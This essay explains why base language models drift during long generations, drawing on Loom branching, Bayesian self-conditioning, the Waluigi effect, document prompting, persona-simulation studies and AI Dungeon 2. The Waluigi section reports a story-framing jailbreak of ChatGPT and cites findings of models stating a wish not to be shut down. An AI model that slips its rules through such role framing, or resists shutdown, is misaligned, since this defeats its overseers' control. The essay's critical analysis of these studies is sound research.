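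Selecting among branches only helps if the branches differ, which is one reason janus works almost exclusively with base models. Users who connected GPT-4's chat version to a Loom-style tool usually had to raise the temperature to 1.2 or 1.3 to get varied branches. The camp group also suggested having a base model produce many directions for a story and a tuned model develop the best of them. They described this as practical experience and had no comparison of base and tuned models of equal ability.

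### Generated text as evidence

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus attribute the drift that Loom's users see partly to self-conditioning, in which each generated token serves as evidence for later ones. If the model answers a question wrongly, it is then continuing a document that contains a wrong answer, and such documents tend to contain more of them. Kees and janus propose using Loom-style tools to speed up AI safety research, with a person supplying the goals that a base model lacks. They list poor long-term coherence among the model's weaknesses.

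Bayes' rule turns this idea into arithmetic. Imagine that only two authors could have written the Marsh opening, a serious crime writer and a parodist. After new text appears,

$$\frac{P(\text{serious} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{parodist} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{serious})}{P(\text{parodist})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{serious})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{parodist})}$$

Suppose the opening gives odds of 9 to 1 for the serious writer over the parodist. The model then happens to produce a silly sentence that the parodist would be six times as likely to write. The odds fall to 9 to 6. A second such sentence lowers them to 9 to 36.

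Suppose also that 10% of the serious writer's sentences are silly and 60% of the parodist's are. The model's chance of writing another silly sentence is then the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each author.

| Silly sentences so far | Odds, serious to parodist | Probability of the serious writer | Chance that the next sentence is silly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15% |
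| 1 | 9 to 6 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 9 to 36 | 20% | 50% |

Two sentences have more than tripled the risk. The model contains no such list of authors, and the calculation treats each sentence as independent once the author is fixed. But a good predictor of human text has to behave roughly as if it were making this inference, because silly sentences come in groups.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) worked out a formal version in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, which studies why a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their simplified setting, every training document has a hidden concept that governs its text. They proved that a model which predicts such documents well can infer the concept shared by the examples, and small models trained only to predict the next token learned to do this on artificial data. The result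 supports the drift account only indirectly, because the examples came from outside the model. It shows that a context can work as evidence about a hidden source, and the drift account follows if the model treats its own sentences the same way.

The account explains why a story that has slipped keeps slipping, but it doesn't explain why nearly every long story should slip. In 85% of runs, the first new sentence is sensible, and the odds in favor of the serious writer rise from 9 to 1 to about 20 to 1. Averaged over all runs, including the silly ones, the probability of the serious writer is still exactly 90%. An ideal predictor would therefore settle on the serious writer in nine runs out of ten and stay there.

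Kees and janus suggest two further possible explanations, the finite context and compounding error. Errors do not always compound, though, since small models in a study by He and colleagues returned to readable prose after a context of shuffled words.

### Why a choice affects the text after it

Selecting branches changes the model's evidence about who is writing. Suppose the user rejects every silly sentence. After three sensible ones, the odds that the author is a serious crime writer are about 103 to 1, and the chance that the next sentence is silly has fallen from 15% to between 10% and 11%, even though the user has typed nothing. The chance never falls below 10%, because the serious writer in this example is sometimes silly too, so the user still has to check each sentence.

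The same figures suggest why users need fewer branches later in a tree. If 15% of continuations have a fault, the chance that three continuations all have it is about 0.3%. Finding something rare takes far more continuations. A plot development that appears in one continuation in twenty has a 34% chance of appearing at least once among eight, and 99% among a hundred.

The AI Safety Camp group found that odd sentences do much less harm in fiction than in scientific papers. A story can continue well after an unexpected event because good authors also write unexpected events. In a paper, a false claim or a confused method is a strong sign of bad work, so the model continues the text as a bad paper.

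In an invented example, a story and a paper both start with odds of 9 to 1 that the author is competent. If a strange event is 1.5 times likelier in a careless story than in a good one, the story's author is still 86% likely to be competent after it. If an elementary mistake is 20 times likelier in a bad paper than in a good one, the probability for the paper's author drops to 31%. In fiction, clumsy style is a bigger problem than a strange event, because a few clumsy paragraphs are good evidence of a clumsy author, and the story may continue in that manner even if the plot is intact. The same group found poetry difficult, and thought that some non-fiction, such as moral philosophy, might tolerate variation better than most.

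### The Waluigi effect

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a forum post from March 2023, argues that a character is likely to turn into its own opposite for the same reason. Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. The post makes two separate claims. The first is that training a model to have some property makes it easier to draw out the opposite property. The second, which the author calls a conjecture, is that a character in a long enough text will tend to flip into its opposite and stay there.

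In the post's example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and is being forced to hide it. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Stories also give heroes enemies with the opposite qualities, such as the cruel Cruella de Vil and the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians*. And once a text has described a character in detail, describing the opposite character takes very little more information, because the same traits only have to be reversed. By this reasoning, a prompt that states three times that Marsh hates gadgets could resemble the start of a story in which she falls for one.

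The argument that the flip lasts depends on the claim that a sincere croissant-hater would never praise a croissant, so a single line of praise rules out a sincere Bob. No number of complaints can rule out a Bob who secretly loves croissants, because he can say everything a sincere hater would say.

Readers soon pointed out that "can happen at any time" does not imply "will happen". One proposed a simple case in which a sincere Bob always writes A, a pretender writes A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the sincere Bob, so after ten As the odds are 1,024 to 1. Even in an endless text, the chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, because that is the chance that Bob was a pretender from the beginning.

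Another reader answered that a model's context holds only part of a long text. With a context of ten tokens, the probability of the pretender never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B must come eventually. If the pretender writes only B after that, the text never returns to A. The conjecture then holds in principle, but the average wait for the first B is about 2,050 tokens, and it doubles with every token added to the context, reaching about two million with a context of 20 tokens.

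The result changes again if the pretender slips only once in 1,000 tokens, because his good behaviour is then hardly evidence of sincerity. With GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens, the probability that the character is a pretender would stay above 11%, and the average wait for a slip would be about 9,000 tokens, which a long story could reach. So the conjecture depends on how well the pretenders in a model's distribution pretend, which the post does not measure. Its author conceded that flips are not inevitable and that a character may instead fall into other lasting states, such as repeating one word for ever.

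Other readers objected to the account of fiction. Authors usually plant clues before a twist, so a scene without clues should make the twist less likely. Villains also reform, although less often than apparent friends turn out to be traitors. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply from later in 2023, disputes the first claim for simple properties whose opposites are already common in the training text. Its author suggests that training a model towards such a property would not make the opposite easier to reach.

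The evidence in the original post comes from chatbots rather than base models. Its author examined a published list of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude, and found none in which it became polite again. But people had collected those conversations because the chatbot misbehaved, so quick recoveries were less likely to be included. Ordinary self-conditioning would also keep a rude speaker rude, without any hidden opposite. The author also got ChatGPT to break its rules by casting it as a rebel in a story about tyranny, which shows that a user can cause a flip deliberately. The post also cites tests by Perez and colleagues in which further training on human ratings made some worrying answers more common, such as a stated wish not to be shut down. Those tests used separate questions and did not follow a character through a long text.

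One commenter remembered flips happening sooner than a limited context would explain, while another had never seen one and suspected that people were picking examples where the flip came quickly. To test this directly, researchers could have a base model write many stories that start with the same character, then count how often a trait reverses and how often it reverses back. The second count is needed to distinguish a flip from the ordinary loss of a trait.

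Either way, the practical advice for someone writing with Loom is to remove the first line in which Marsh admires a gadget, because it is easy to remove then and much harder to undo once ten paragraphs have built on it.

### Counting the choices and the cost

Users of Loom measure selection in bits. A choice between two equally likely options conveys one bit, and a choice among $n$ equally likely options conveys $\log_2 n$ bits. Picking one of eight branches therefore conveys at most 3 bits, and fewer if the pick was predictable, for instance because the other seven were obviously broken.

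A writer who chooses among eight branches in each of ten rounds makes up to 30 bits of selection, enough to single out one path among about a billion, and reads 80 passages to do so. If the same 80 passages formed eight complete stories of ten passages each, choosing one story would provide only 3 bits. This is the main advantage of branching over regenerating a whole text. It works only if she can recognise a good direction early, since a passage that reads well may still lead nowhere.

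The pseudonymous essayist Gwern applied this kind of count to pictures in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*. He estimated that five to ten rounds of choosing the best of four images had added fewer than 20 bits to one illustration, about as much as its short written prompt. By his estimate, the finished picture contained at most 65 bits of his own decisions, about six times as many as a typical blog illustration, but took closer to a hundred times the effort. He used many of his choices to reject malformed images that a better generator would not have produced. Similarly, a writer who uses her picks to remove loops and formatting errors from text has fewer left for shaping the plot.

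The count also helps readers judge a published sample, because a passage chosen from four attempts is reasonable evidence of what a model normally writes, while one chosen from ten thousand is not. In the comments on the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, one reader complained of not knowing how impressed to be by a model's output without knowing how many attempts people had searched through to find it. Another replied that janus usually states the bits of selection, though perhaps not the information added by typing.

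Reading the branches also takes time. A writer who chooses among eight continuations of 100 tokens each, ten times in a row, reads about 6,000 words to get a 750-word story. At 250 words a minute, that takes 24 minutes, not counting any time spent going back. With two continuations at each step, it would take six minutes. *loom*, the program's documentation, links to a recorded session that lasted 45 minutes in real time. Janus's largest tree has about 10,000 pages, and its longest single branch has about 300, so at least 97% of the text lies off that branch.

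Almost all the evidence that this effort keeps a story on topic comes from practitioners. Reynolds and McDonell, whose five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3, reported that coherence over long stretches was surprisingly easy to maintain, even though the model could no longer read the early chapters. Continuations often implied the right past events anyway, and when they did not, a brief reminder from the writer was usually enough. But Reynolds and McDonell did not compare these stories with unselected ones or have outside readers rate them. Kees and janus call much of the evidence for their wider research proposal anecdotal. The closest measured results are for automatic reranking, which Spataru and colleagues tried on Llama 2. It improved the accuracy of biographies, but they did not test it on fiction.

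Newer tools could make such a comparison easier. Coloom, from June 2026, saves the whole tree with the probability of each token and records whether a person or a model wrote each part. A researcher could use files like these to continue the rejected branches automatically, then ask readers who don't know which branches were rejected how well each version keeps to its opening. The only tree in *First Cloth* has four parts and came from a software test, so it isn't enough for this comparison.

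Selection is also a slow way to get something specific. If one continuation in a thousand has Marsh find a door behind the bookcase, a writer would need about a thousand attempts to see it once. She could instead type "Behind the bookcase" and let the model finish the sentence. Janus also adds half a sentence or a single word where selection alone would take too long.

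## Prompting base models with documents and life stories

A base model continues documents, so someone who wants a particular text can write the opening of a document that would naturally contain it. Typing "Behind the bookcase" is a small example of this kind of prompting, and the same method can set up a whole story. GPT-3 users worked out how to do this in 2020 and 2021, mostly by trial and error, and shared what they found on blogs and social media.

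Take the bare instruction "Write a scene in which Inspector Marsh, a terse detective who hates gadgets, questions a lamp salesman in 1931." A base model may write the scene. But sentences like this one also appear in lists of writing exercises, so it may continue with a word limit or a second exercise instead. A writer could turn the instruction into this page:

> THE LAMP SELLER
>
> The fourth Inspector Marsh novel
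>
> Chapter Nine
>
> Marsh had owned one gadget in her life, an electric kettle, and by the winter of 1931 she had given it to her sister. The salesman did not know this. He put eleven lamps on her desk and switched them all on.
>
> "Off," said Marsh. "Where were you on Tuesday?"

The title and chapter heading belong to a novel rather than a worksheet. A ninth chapter also implies that the author established who Marsh is in the previous eight. Her dislike of gadgets is shown through what she did with the kettle, and the last line is a question that the salesman has to answer. The model could still drift off topic when chapter nine ends, because the next page of a real book could be chapter ten or an advertisement for the fifth novel.

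### Translation prompts for GPT-3

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, recommend a prompt that fits the continuation the user wants and is inconsistent with those the user doesn't want. An ambiguous prompt leads to continuations that suit different situations. In their example, the prompt is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3's most common mistake was to write another French sentence, and with a similar prompt it sometimes printed blanks, as if for a student to fill in. A better prompt puts the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the next line, where hardly anything but a translation could follow.

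They tried several prompts on Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3. The scores below use BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Prompt | Solved examples in the prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wording | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's wording | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's wording | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
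| Language labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language labels | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language labels | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A scene with a masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With Curie, the labels alone beat ten solved examples in OpenAI's wording, but with Babbage they fell slightly short. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples mostly help the model identify the task, since ten sentence pairs are hardly enough to teach French. Their evidence comes from a single task. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3, higher than any in the table, using 64 examples on a model that was probably the same size as Curie. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of limits on OpenAI's service.

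A single example made the label prompt worse in both models. Judging from the output, GPT-3 treated the example as an earlier part of the same text and carried its subject into the translation. Likewise, if a novelist pastes in a sample scene in which Marsh solves a poisoning, poison may turn up in the new scene.

Reynolds and McDonell suggested using a familiar situation to prompt for behaviour that is hard to describe. An instruction to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes could easily produce a comic dialogue in which the speaker always finds the user wrong and becomes increasingly exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities, and Reynolds and McDonell expected it to be more stable because the situation is so common in human writing. They based this advice on experience with GPT-3, not on measurements.

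They also warned that a model can derail whenever its own output becomes part of its prompt. One remedy was a template in which the model fills short gaps between passages written by a person. In their example, the person writes a story about a machine that finds the best expert for any question. GPT-3 fills in the expert's name, which was Elon Musk in the published run, and a few lines about him. The person's text then resumes and repeats the question just before the answer begins.

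### A chatbot that checks for stray questions

A chatbot's user also writes part of the document and can lead it off topic. Andrew Mayne's *A simple method to keep GPT-3 focused in a conversation* describes a music chatbot whose prompt consists of one line about its purpose and three sample exchanges. After a user asks for a good film to watch, it soon becomes a chatbot about films.

Mayne's solution is to add a line between each question and its answer that indicates whether the question is about music. In his samples, the line contains "Yes" for questions about songs and "No" for a question about whether Frank Sinatra was an astronaut, which is followed by a polite refusal. When a new question arrives, GPT-3 fills in "Yes" or "No" before it writes the reply. This makes self-conditioning useful, because that word is then strong evidence for what the reply should be. Software can also read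 the "Yes" or "No" and act on it.

Mayne found that GPT-3 was more likely to refuse to help rob a music store when given this prompt. He gives no success rates, and he recommends other safeguards too. He identifies the model only as GPT-3, a name that has been used for both base and instruction-tuned versions.

A writer could adapt the idea by following each paragraph with a bracketed note on whether the year is still 1931 and Marsh is still terse. But novels rarely contain such notes, so the document would look like an annotated draft, and the prose might change to match. The note would also come after any faulty paragraph, which would stay in the context unless the software deleted it.

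### Anthology and its backstories

Researchers who simulate opinion polls have tested document prompts on base models more systematically. They often describe each respondent with a list of traits such as age, income and party, but one list fits many people, just as the opening about Marsh fits many inspectors. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a backstory, a first-person account of a person's life, in a method called Anthology.

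The backstories came from prompting davinci-002, a base model from OpenAI, with the question "Tell me about yourself" and a blank answer to fill in. The project's models wrote about 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. One narrator, in their sixties, remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk. On the day before payday, the narrator's mother would spend the child's allowance on red roses at 29 cents a stem, and the child wanted bread but did not dare protest. The passage gives the narrator's age and describes childhood poverty, but it also suggests a temperament and a way of talking, which a list of traits would leave out.

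Moon and colleagues worded the question plainly because academic language drew answers from more educated narrators. They found instruction-tuned models unsuitable because the models gave short, evasive answers.

Many backstories never mention the traits a pollster needs. The researchers therefore put demographic questions after each backstory and had a model answer each question 40 times. If 30 of the 40 answers gave an age over 65, they would assign the narrator a 75% probability of being over 65. GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, also extracted age, income and education from stories that stated them.

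### Matching narrators to respondents

Let respondent $i$ have the traits $t_{i1}$ to $t_{ik}$, and let $d_{jl}$ be the uncertain value of trait $l$ for narrator $j$. The weight of a match is the probability that the narrator has all of the respondent's traits, treating the traits as independent:

$$w_{ij} = \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(d_{jl} = t_{il})$$

Suppose the respondent is a woman over 65 whose education ended with high school. A narrator with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% for these three traits has a weight of 0.36.

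The researchers compared two ways of using the weights. Greedy matching gives every respondent the narrator with the highest weight, even if several respondents share one narrator. Maximum weight matching uses each narrator at most once and looks for the highest total. Here is a small invented case:

| | Narrator A | Narrator B |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Respondent 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

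Greedy matching gives narrator A to both respondents. Maximum weight matching gives B to the first and A to the second, because the weights of that pairing total 1.0 and those of the other pairing total only 0.7. The first respondent gets a slightly worse match so that the second can have a tolerable one.

After matching, the researchers added the respondent's real traits to the backstory. An Anthology prompt therefore contained both a life story and the information found in an ordinary trait list, and the two could conflict if the match was poor.

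### Results on three Pew surveys

The human answers came from three surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The 2018 survey covered medicine and food, and the two from 2021 covered politics and artificial intelligence. Moon and colleagues used about 2,500 respondents and six to eight multiple-choice questions from each survey. Two base models, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, answered as the narrators. For comparison, the models also answered when prompted with either a short biography assembled from the respondent's traits or a list of demographic questions and answers.

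The main measure was the Wasserstein distance between human and simulated answers. It reflects how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set into the other. The last row of the table gives a realistic lower limit for this distance by comparing random halves of the human sample with each other.

| Prompt | Llama, medicine and food | Llama, politics | Llama, AI | Mixtral, medicine and food | Mixtral, politics | Mixtral, AI |
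|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Backstory, greedy matching | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, backstories brought the simulated answers closer to the human answers than the better of the two baselines did, by 5%, 10% and 3% on the three surveys. With Mixtral, backstories did better by 5% on the medicine and food survey but worse than the short biography on the other two. Moon and colleagues write that Anthology beat the baselines on every measure with both models, which is too strong. Even with backstories, the simulated answers under greedy matching were more than three times as far from the human answers as one half of the human sample was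 from the other.

A second measure tested whether answers went together as they do in people. Someone who distrusts one food technology may distrust another, for example. For every pair of questions, the researchers calculated the correlation across human respondents and across simulated ones. They then combined the differences into a single number:

$$d = \lVert \Sigma_V - \Sigma_H \rVert_F$$

Here $\Sigma_V$ and $\Sigma_H$ are the tables of correlations for virtual and human respondents. The formula squares the difference in each cell, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. Backstories with greedy matching beat both baselines in five of the six cases, once by only 0.765 to 0.767. This result is better evidence for backstories than the result on the first measure, since a population can have the right average opinions while its members hold odd combinations of them.

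In their abstract, Moon and colleagues report gains of up to 18% in matching the human answers and 27% in consistency. According to their results section, these figures compare greedy with random matching for Llama on the 2018 survey, so they do not measure the advantage over a trait list. The distances fell from 0.270 to 0.227 (about 16%) and from 1.362 to 1.070 (about 21%).

With Llama, random matching also did worse on the first measure than either baseline. A detailed life story about the wrong person was less useful than a bare list of the right traits, so a novelist who pastes in a long character sketch should make sure it describes Marsh.

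The researchers repeated the 2018 survey with instruction-tuned models. With greedy matching, the tuned version of Llama-3-70B had a distance of 0.413, compared with 0.227 for the base version. Mixtral's distance rose from 0.247 for the base version to 0.472 for the tuned one. Size also mattered. The small base model Llama-3-8B had a distance of 0.416, no better than the tuned Llama-3-70B.

### From one question to an interview

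Anthology's single question could not reliably produce a long backstory, so Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, used an interview instead. They had a base model answer open-ended questions from the American Voices Project, an oral-history programme, one at a time, with all the earlier questions and answers in the context. Ten questions produced about 2,100 words on average.

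A longer text gives a base model more chances to drift. One narrator was born and raised in California but later claimed to have always lived in another state. Some answers ended in computer code. Another answer thanked a user of Freesound.org for "the hurdy-gurdy sounds", as if the interview had turned into podcast credits. The Marsh story turns into a lamp review in the same way.

The Anthology researchers had read their backstories themselves and removed the bad ones. For the interviews, Kang and colleagues instead used an instruction-tuned model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0, as a critic. It rejected any answer that contradicted an earlier fact or contained text that obviously didn't belong, such as code, a repeated question or a remark by another speaker. After each rejection, the base model wrote a new answer. The critic did not judge opinions or style, and it could not rewrite anything.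 This procedure, a form of rejection sampling, produced about 40,000 backstories.

Some invented numbers show why it helps to check each answer separately. Suppose one answer in ten has a fault, and faults are independent. Only 35% of ten-answer interviews would be free of faults, so discarding whole interviews would mean generating nearly three for each good one. Now suppose a critic checks each answer, catches 90% of the faults and never rejects a good answer. Only about 1.1% of accepted answers would be faulty, and about 90% of interviews would be free of faults. The base model would have to write only about 10% more answers to replace the rejected ones. In practice the saving would probably be greater, because an uncorrected fault makes later ones more likely.

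### Party members and outsiders

To test the interviews, Kang and colleagues chose questions on which stereotypes mislead. They call it deep binding when a model answers as a Republican would, for example, and shallow binding when it answers as other people imagine a Republican would. Their three surveys asked Democrats and Republicans about their own party, the other party, and what the other party thinks of them. They tested five base models.

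One measure was the gap between how a party's members rate it and how its opponents rate it. In the human survey, this gap was about 1.6 for both parties. With Mixtral-8x22B, a list of demographic answers produced gaps of 0.69 and 0.59, Anthology's short backstories produced 0.71 and 0.60, and the interviews produced 1.26 and 1.32. The interviews' gaps were about twice as large as Anthology's but still understated the hostility between real partisans.

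People also tend to exaggerate how extreme the other side's views of the parties are. On one measure of this, human respondents had a gap of 1.18. Llama-3.1-70B, prompted with a list of demographic answers, produced a gap of −0.77, which is in the wrong direction. Its gap was 0.72 with Anthology and 1.01 with the interviews. For Republicans in the survey of party ratings, though, Anthology matched the human answers more closely than the interviews did in two of the five models.

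Kang and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 87% in Wasserstein distance. The figure probably comes from a test in which Anthology scored 0.058 and the interviews scored 0.031. Anthology's score is 87% higher than the interviews' score, but the reduction from 0.058 to 0.031 is 47%.

They also tested a method built on GPT-4o, in which simulated experts first wrote notes on the backstory and the model then reasoned about each answer. Its rating gaps were 1.26 and 1.49, slightly closer to the human ones than the base models' best. But its Cohen's *d*, the gap divided by the typical spread of answers within each group, was 3.6 and 3.8, compared with 2.2 and 2.3 for humans. Dividing the gaps by these values shows that GPT-4o's answers were only about half as spread out as those of real people, so its simulated partisans agreed with one another too much. The method differed from the others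 in more than the type of model, so this comparison cannot show how much of the excess agreement came from instruction tuning.

The most useful results on drift come from an experiment with the base model Mistral-Small on one of the three surveys. Longer interviews brought the model's answers closer to the human ones. So did the critic, which reduced the Wasserstein distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. A contradiction in the backstory therefore also weakens the character's influence on what the model writes next.

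*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) moves from opinions to choices about money. In one game, a player divides a sum with a stranger from the same party or the other one. In a study by Iyengar and Westwood, human Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side by 0.66 and 0.65. The base model Qwen-2.5 72B came close to these figures when prompted with interview backstories (0.72 and 0.73), but not when prompted with a demographic list (1.66 and 0.26).

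These prompts also included a question about the current year, with the answer fixed as the year of the original study, and a filter for inconsistent output. Moon and colleagues think semantic drift in base models comes partly from training on short segments of text. The Republicans simulated by Mistral-Small showed no favouritism when the prompts had the interviews but neither addition, and their favouritism reached 0.58 with both. The authors describe the filter in one passage as removing unsuitable answers and in another as restating the persona's identity during the game, so the source of the improvement is hard to identify.

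### Tandem models

A critic can stop a bad answer, but it doesn't look for the best one. In their 2026 paper on persona mixture models, Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidates for a character's next line and an instruction-tuned model picks one. If $U(c)$ is the set of candidates for the dialogue $c$, and $s(u, c)$ is the tuned model's score for candidate $u$, the chosen line is

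$$\hat{u} = \underset{u \in U(c)}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; s(u, c)$$

The tuned model has to copy its choice word for word, because if it could edit the line, it would probably make the character sound like an assistant. The arrangement resembles Loom, with a tuned model choosing in place of the human writer. It also fits Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 observation that GPT-3 was much more reliable at spotting a bizarre passage than at avoiding one.

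Kang and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the tuned model first writes a plan based on the speaker's beliefs and aims, then scores the candidates. In the other, it checks the candidates in order and picks the first that passes every item on a checklist. In one test, the speaker was a Reddit user defending a favourite character class in a video game. The tandem model chose a lower-case reply that included the words "i just love spamming buttons", which a polite assistant would probably not write.

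The tests compared each of seven base models with its own tuned version on Reddit threads, two collections of chats between people and AI systems, and two sets of conversations about travel or bookings. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated lines matches a collection of human ones, and a score of 1 means no measurable difference. On Reddit and the AI chats, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The tuned models scored substantially lower, while the tandem model scored close to the base models.

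Another test compared sequences of three turns with human sequences, based on what speakers do in each turn, such as asking for something or giving information. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the tandem model scored 0.28, three larger base models scored about 0.33, and their tuned versions scored between 0.32 and 0.39. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B did slightly better than its base version, so base models don't always have the advantage.

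In the travel conversations, human speakers mentioned an average of 0.9 of their listed preferences per turn, base models between 0.9 and 1.2, and tuned models between 2.8 and 6.6. The equivalent in fiction would be Marsh announcing in every line that she is terse and hates gadgets, which would match her description perfectly but be unbearable to read.

In these tests, the model received the conversation as humans had written it and wrote only the next turn. Human text then replaced that turn before the next prediction, so an odd line could not cause drift in later ones. The results show that base models write more lifelike single turns and that a tuned selector need not spoil them, but they do not show how long either kind of model can keep a character going on its own text.

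### Characters that agree and always answer

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026), in *Breaking the Assistant Mold*, examined game characters made by tuned models. They used each of two existing methods to create 1,000 characters across ten settings, including a rural Texas town and a medieval city. GPT-4o played the characters in the main test, and they repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.

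Qraitem and colleagues first asked every character to agree or disagree with ten moral statements, for example that it is bad to lie. The characters overwhelmingly agreed, which the researchers call a positive moral bias. They then asked each character ten personal questions, such as "What are you anxious about?" Almost all the characters answered directly, though a real stranger might have changed the subject. The researchers call this the helpful assistant bias. Both biases are a problem in a detective story, where the murderer needs to lie and the witnesses need something to hide.

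Their remedy, PersonaWeaver, chooses a character's place in the world separately from the character's behaviour. One list contains eight moral outlooks, from protecting the vulnerable to cheating whenever it is advantageous. Another has eight ways of reacting to a question, including refusal, hesitation and hostility. The program combines items at random, then has a language model correct impossible combinations such as a two-year-old with a job. The resulting characters disagreed and refused much more often, and their replies varied more in length, punctuation and mood.

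Some of this success is unsurprising, since a character instructed to refuse questions will probably refuse them. But it shows that a tuned model can play an unpleasant person when prompted to. Qraitem and colleagues blame the biases on training for helpfulness and on the general tendency of language models to produce likely text. They did not test base models, so they cannot separate the two causes. They also had no human answers for comparison, and most people would agree too that one shouldn't steal.

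### From survey answers to stories

The survey scores from the backstory experiments describe populations, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that a base model with a good life story in its context would keep a character steady through a novel. Suppose 60 people out of 100 favour a policy, and so do 60 simulated people out of 100. The match would still be perfect if a different 60 simulated people favoured the policy the next time they were asked, but readers would not accept Inspector Marsh switching views in this way.

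The measure of correlation between answers is closer to what a novelist needs, but each simulated respondent answered the questions in order with the earlier answers in the context, so a model can look consistent by copying itself. Moon and colleagues noticed that the base model Llama-3-8B tended to repeat its previous choice. With the demographic list, it scored 0.78 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. The human respondents had the same score, although the model's answers were far from theirs.

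Length is another problem. In a survey, the model writes only a few words at a time, just after a backstory that makes up most of the context. In a novel, a 2,100-word interview is less than a tenth of the text once the story has reached 20,000 words, and the rest is the model's own writing, including any mistakes. A story also has several characters to keep distinct, while a backstory establishes only one speaker.

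Still, the interviews are long texts about one person, and the base models needed a critic to keep each one consistent. This is direct evidence about drift, and perhaps more relevant to fiction than the poll results. If the researchers counted the critic's rejections for each question, they could see whether contradictions become more common as an interview gets longer.

The practical difficulty for a writer is getting the model from the life story to the novel. Survey questions follow naturally after an interview, but a third-person chapter does not. A document that could plausibly contain both, such as an author's notebook with an interview of Marsh followed by a draft of chapter nine, would make the chapter a more natural continuation.

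A direct test would have a base model write long stories that open with a trait list, a short backstory or an interview. Every thousand words, software would copy the story so far and ask Marsh the same questions in the copy, about gadgets, her family and the case. Her answers would never enter the main story, so they could not remind the model who she is. Researchers would have to ask each question several times at each point to separate a change in Marsh from ordinary variation between samples. Human readers would also have to review the changes, because by chapter twelve the story may have given her a good reason to change her views.

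## Choosing the training text, from AI Dungeon 2 to TinyStories

A base model can only continue a prompt with the kinds of text in its training data, however good the prompt is. A model trained on millions of product reviews will always give some probability to continuing a paragraph that praises a lamp as a product review. Data curation, which means choosing, ordering or labelling the training text, changes these probabilities before anyone writes a prompt.

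### Interactive stories for GPT-2

Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, released the text-adventure game AI Dungeon 2 in December 2019. The player can type any action, and a language model writes what happens next. An earlier version used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, a history of the game, reproduces a session in which the player's choices included "You attack me with a slice of bread; you don't get a chance."

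For the new version, Walton moved to the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. He fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a smaller set of text, which left it a base model. According to *Here Be Dragons*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he used 30 megabytes of text from an online forum for choose-your-own-adventure stories.

In stories of this kind, the narrator calls the reader "you", describes a situation and waits for a decision. Fine-tuning taught GPT-2 that form, and the game's software helped preserve it. Walton explained in an interview (Harris, 2020, *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*) that the software put players' commands into the second person, so "Search for another book" would enter the story as "You search for another book." Each turn therefore looked like another page from the stories in the corpus. Calderwood (2022)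 similarly describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on stories made with Twine, a tool for branching fiction, as a way to capture their grammar and style.

The stories still lost coherence. In a session from the history, a wizard reaches a ruin in search of a magical book and finds it burnt. When he searches for another, he goes "back to the ruins" the next day, although he hasn't left them in the story. *Here Be Dragons* mentions bandits who hand their sword to a squire because he asks for it. The model learned from the corpus how one turn of an adventure follows another, but the game had no separate record of who was holding the sword. On each turn, the software gave GPT-2 the opening and the player's last ten prompts. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (Hua and Raley, 2023) describes a "remember" command that let players add facts to the text the model received at every step.

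Fine-tuning had not erased what GPT-2 learned in its original training either. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text, about 1,300 times as much as Walton's corpus. A player who began an interview with Gandhi would get answers in something like Gandhi's manner. That flexibility was part of the game's appeal, but it also meant that a story could still drift into any other kind of document GPT-2 had learned to write.

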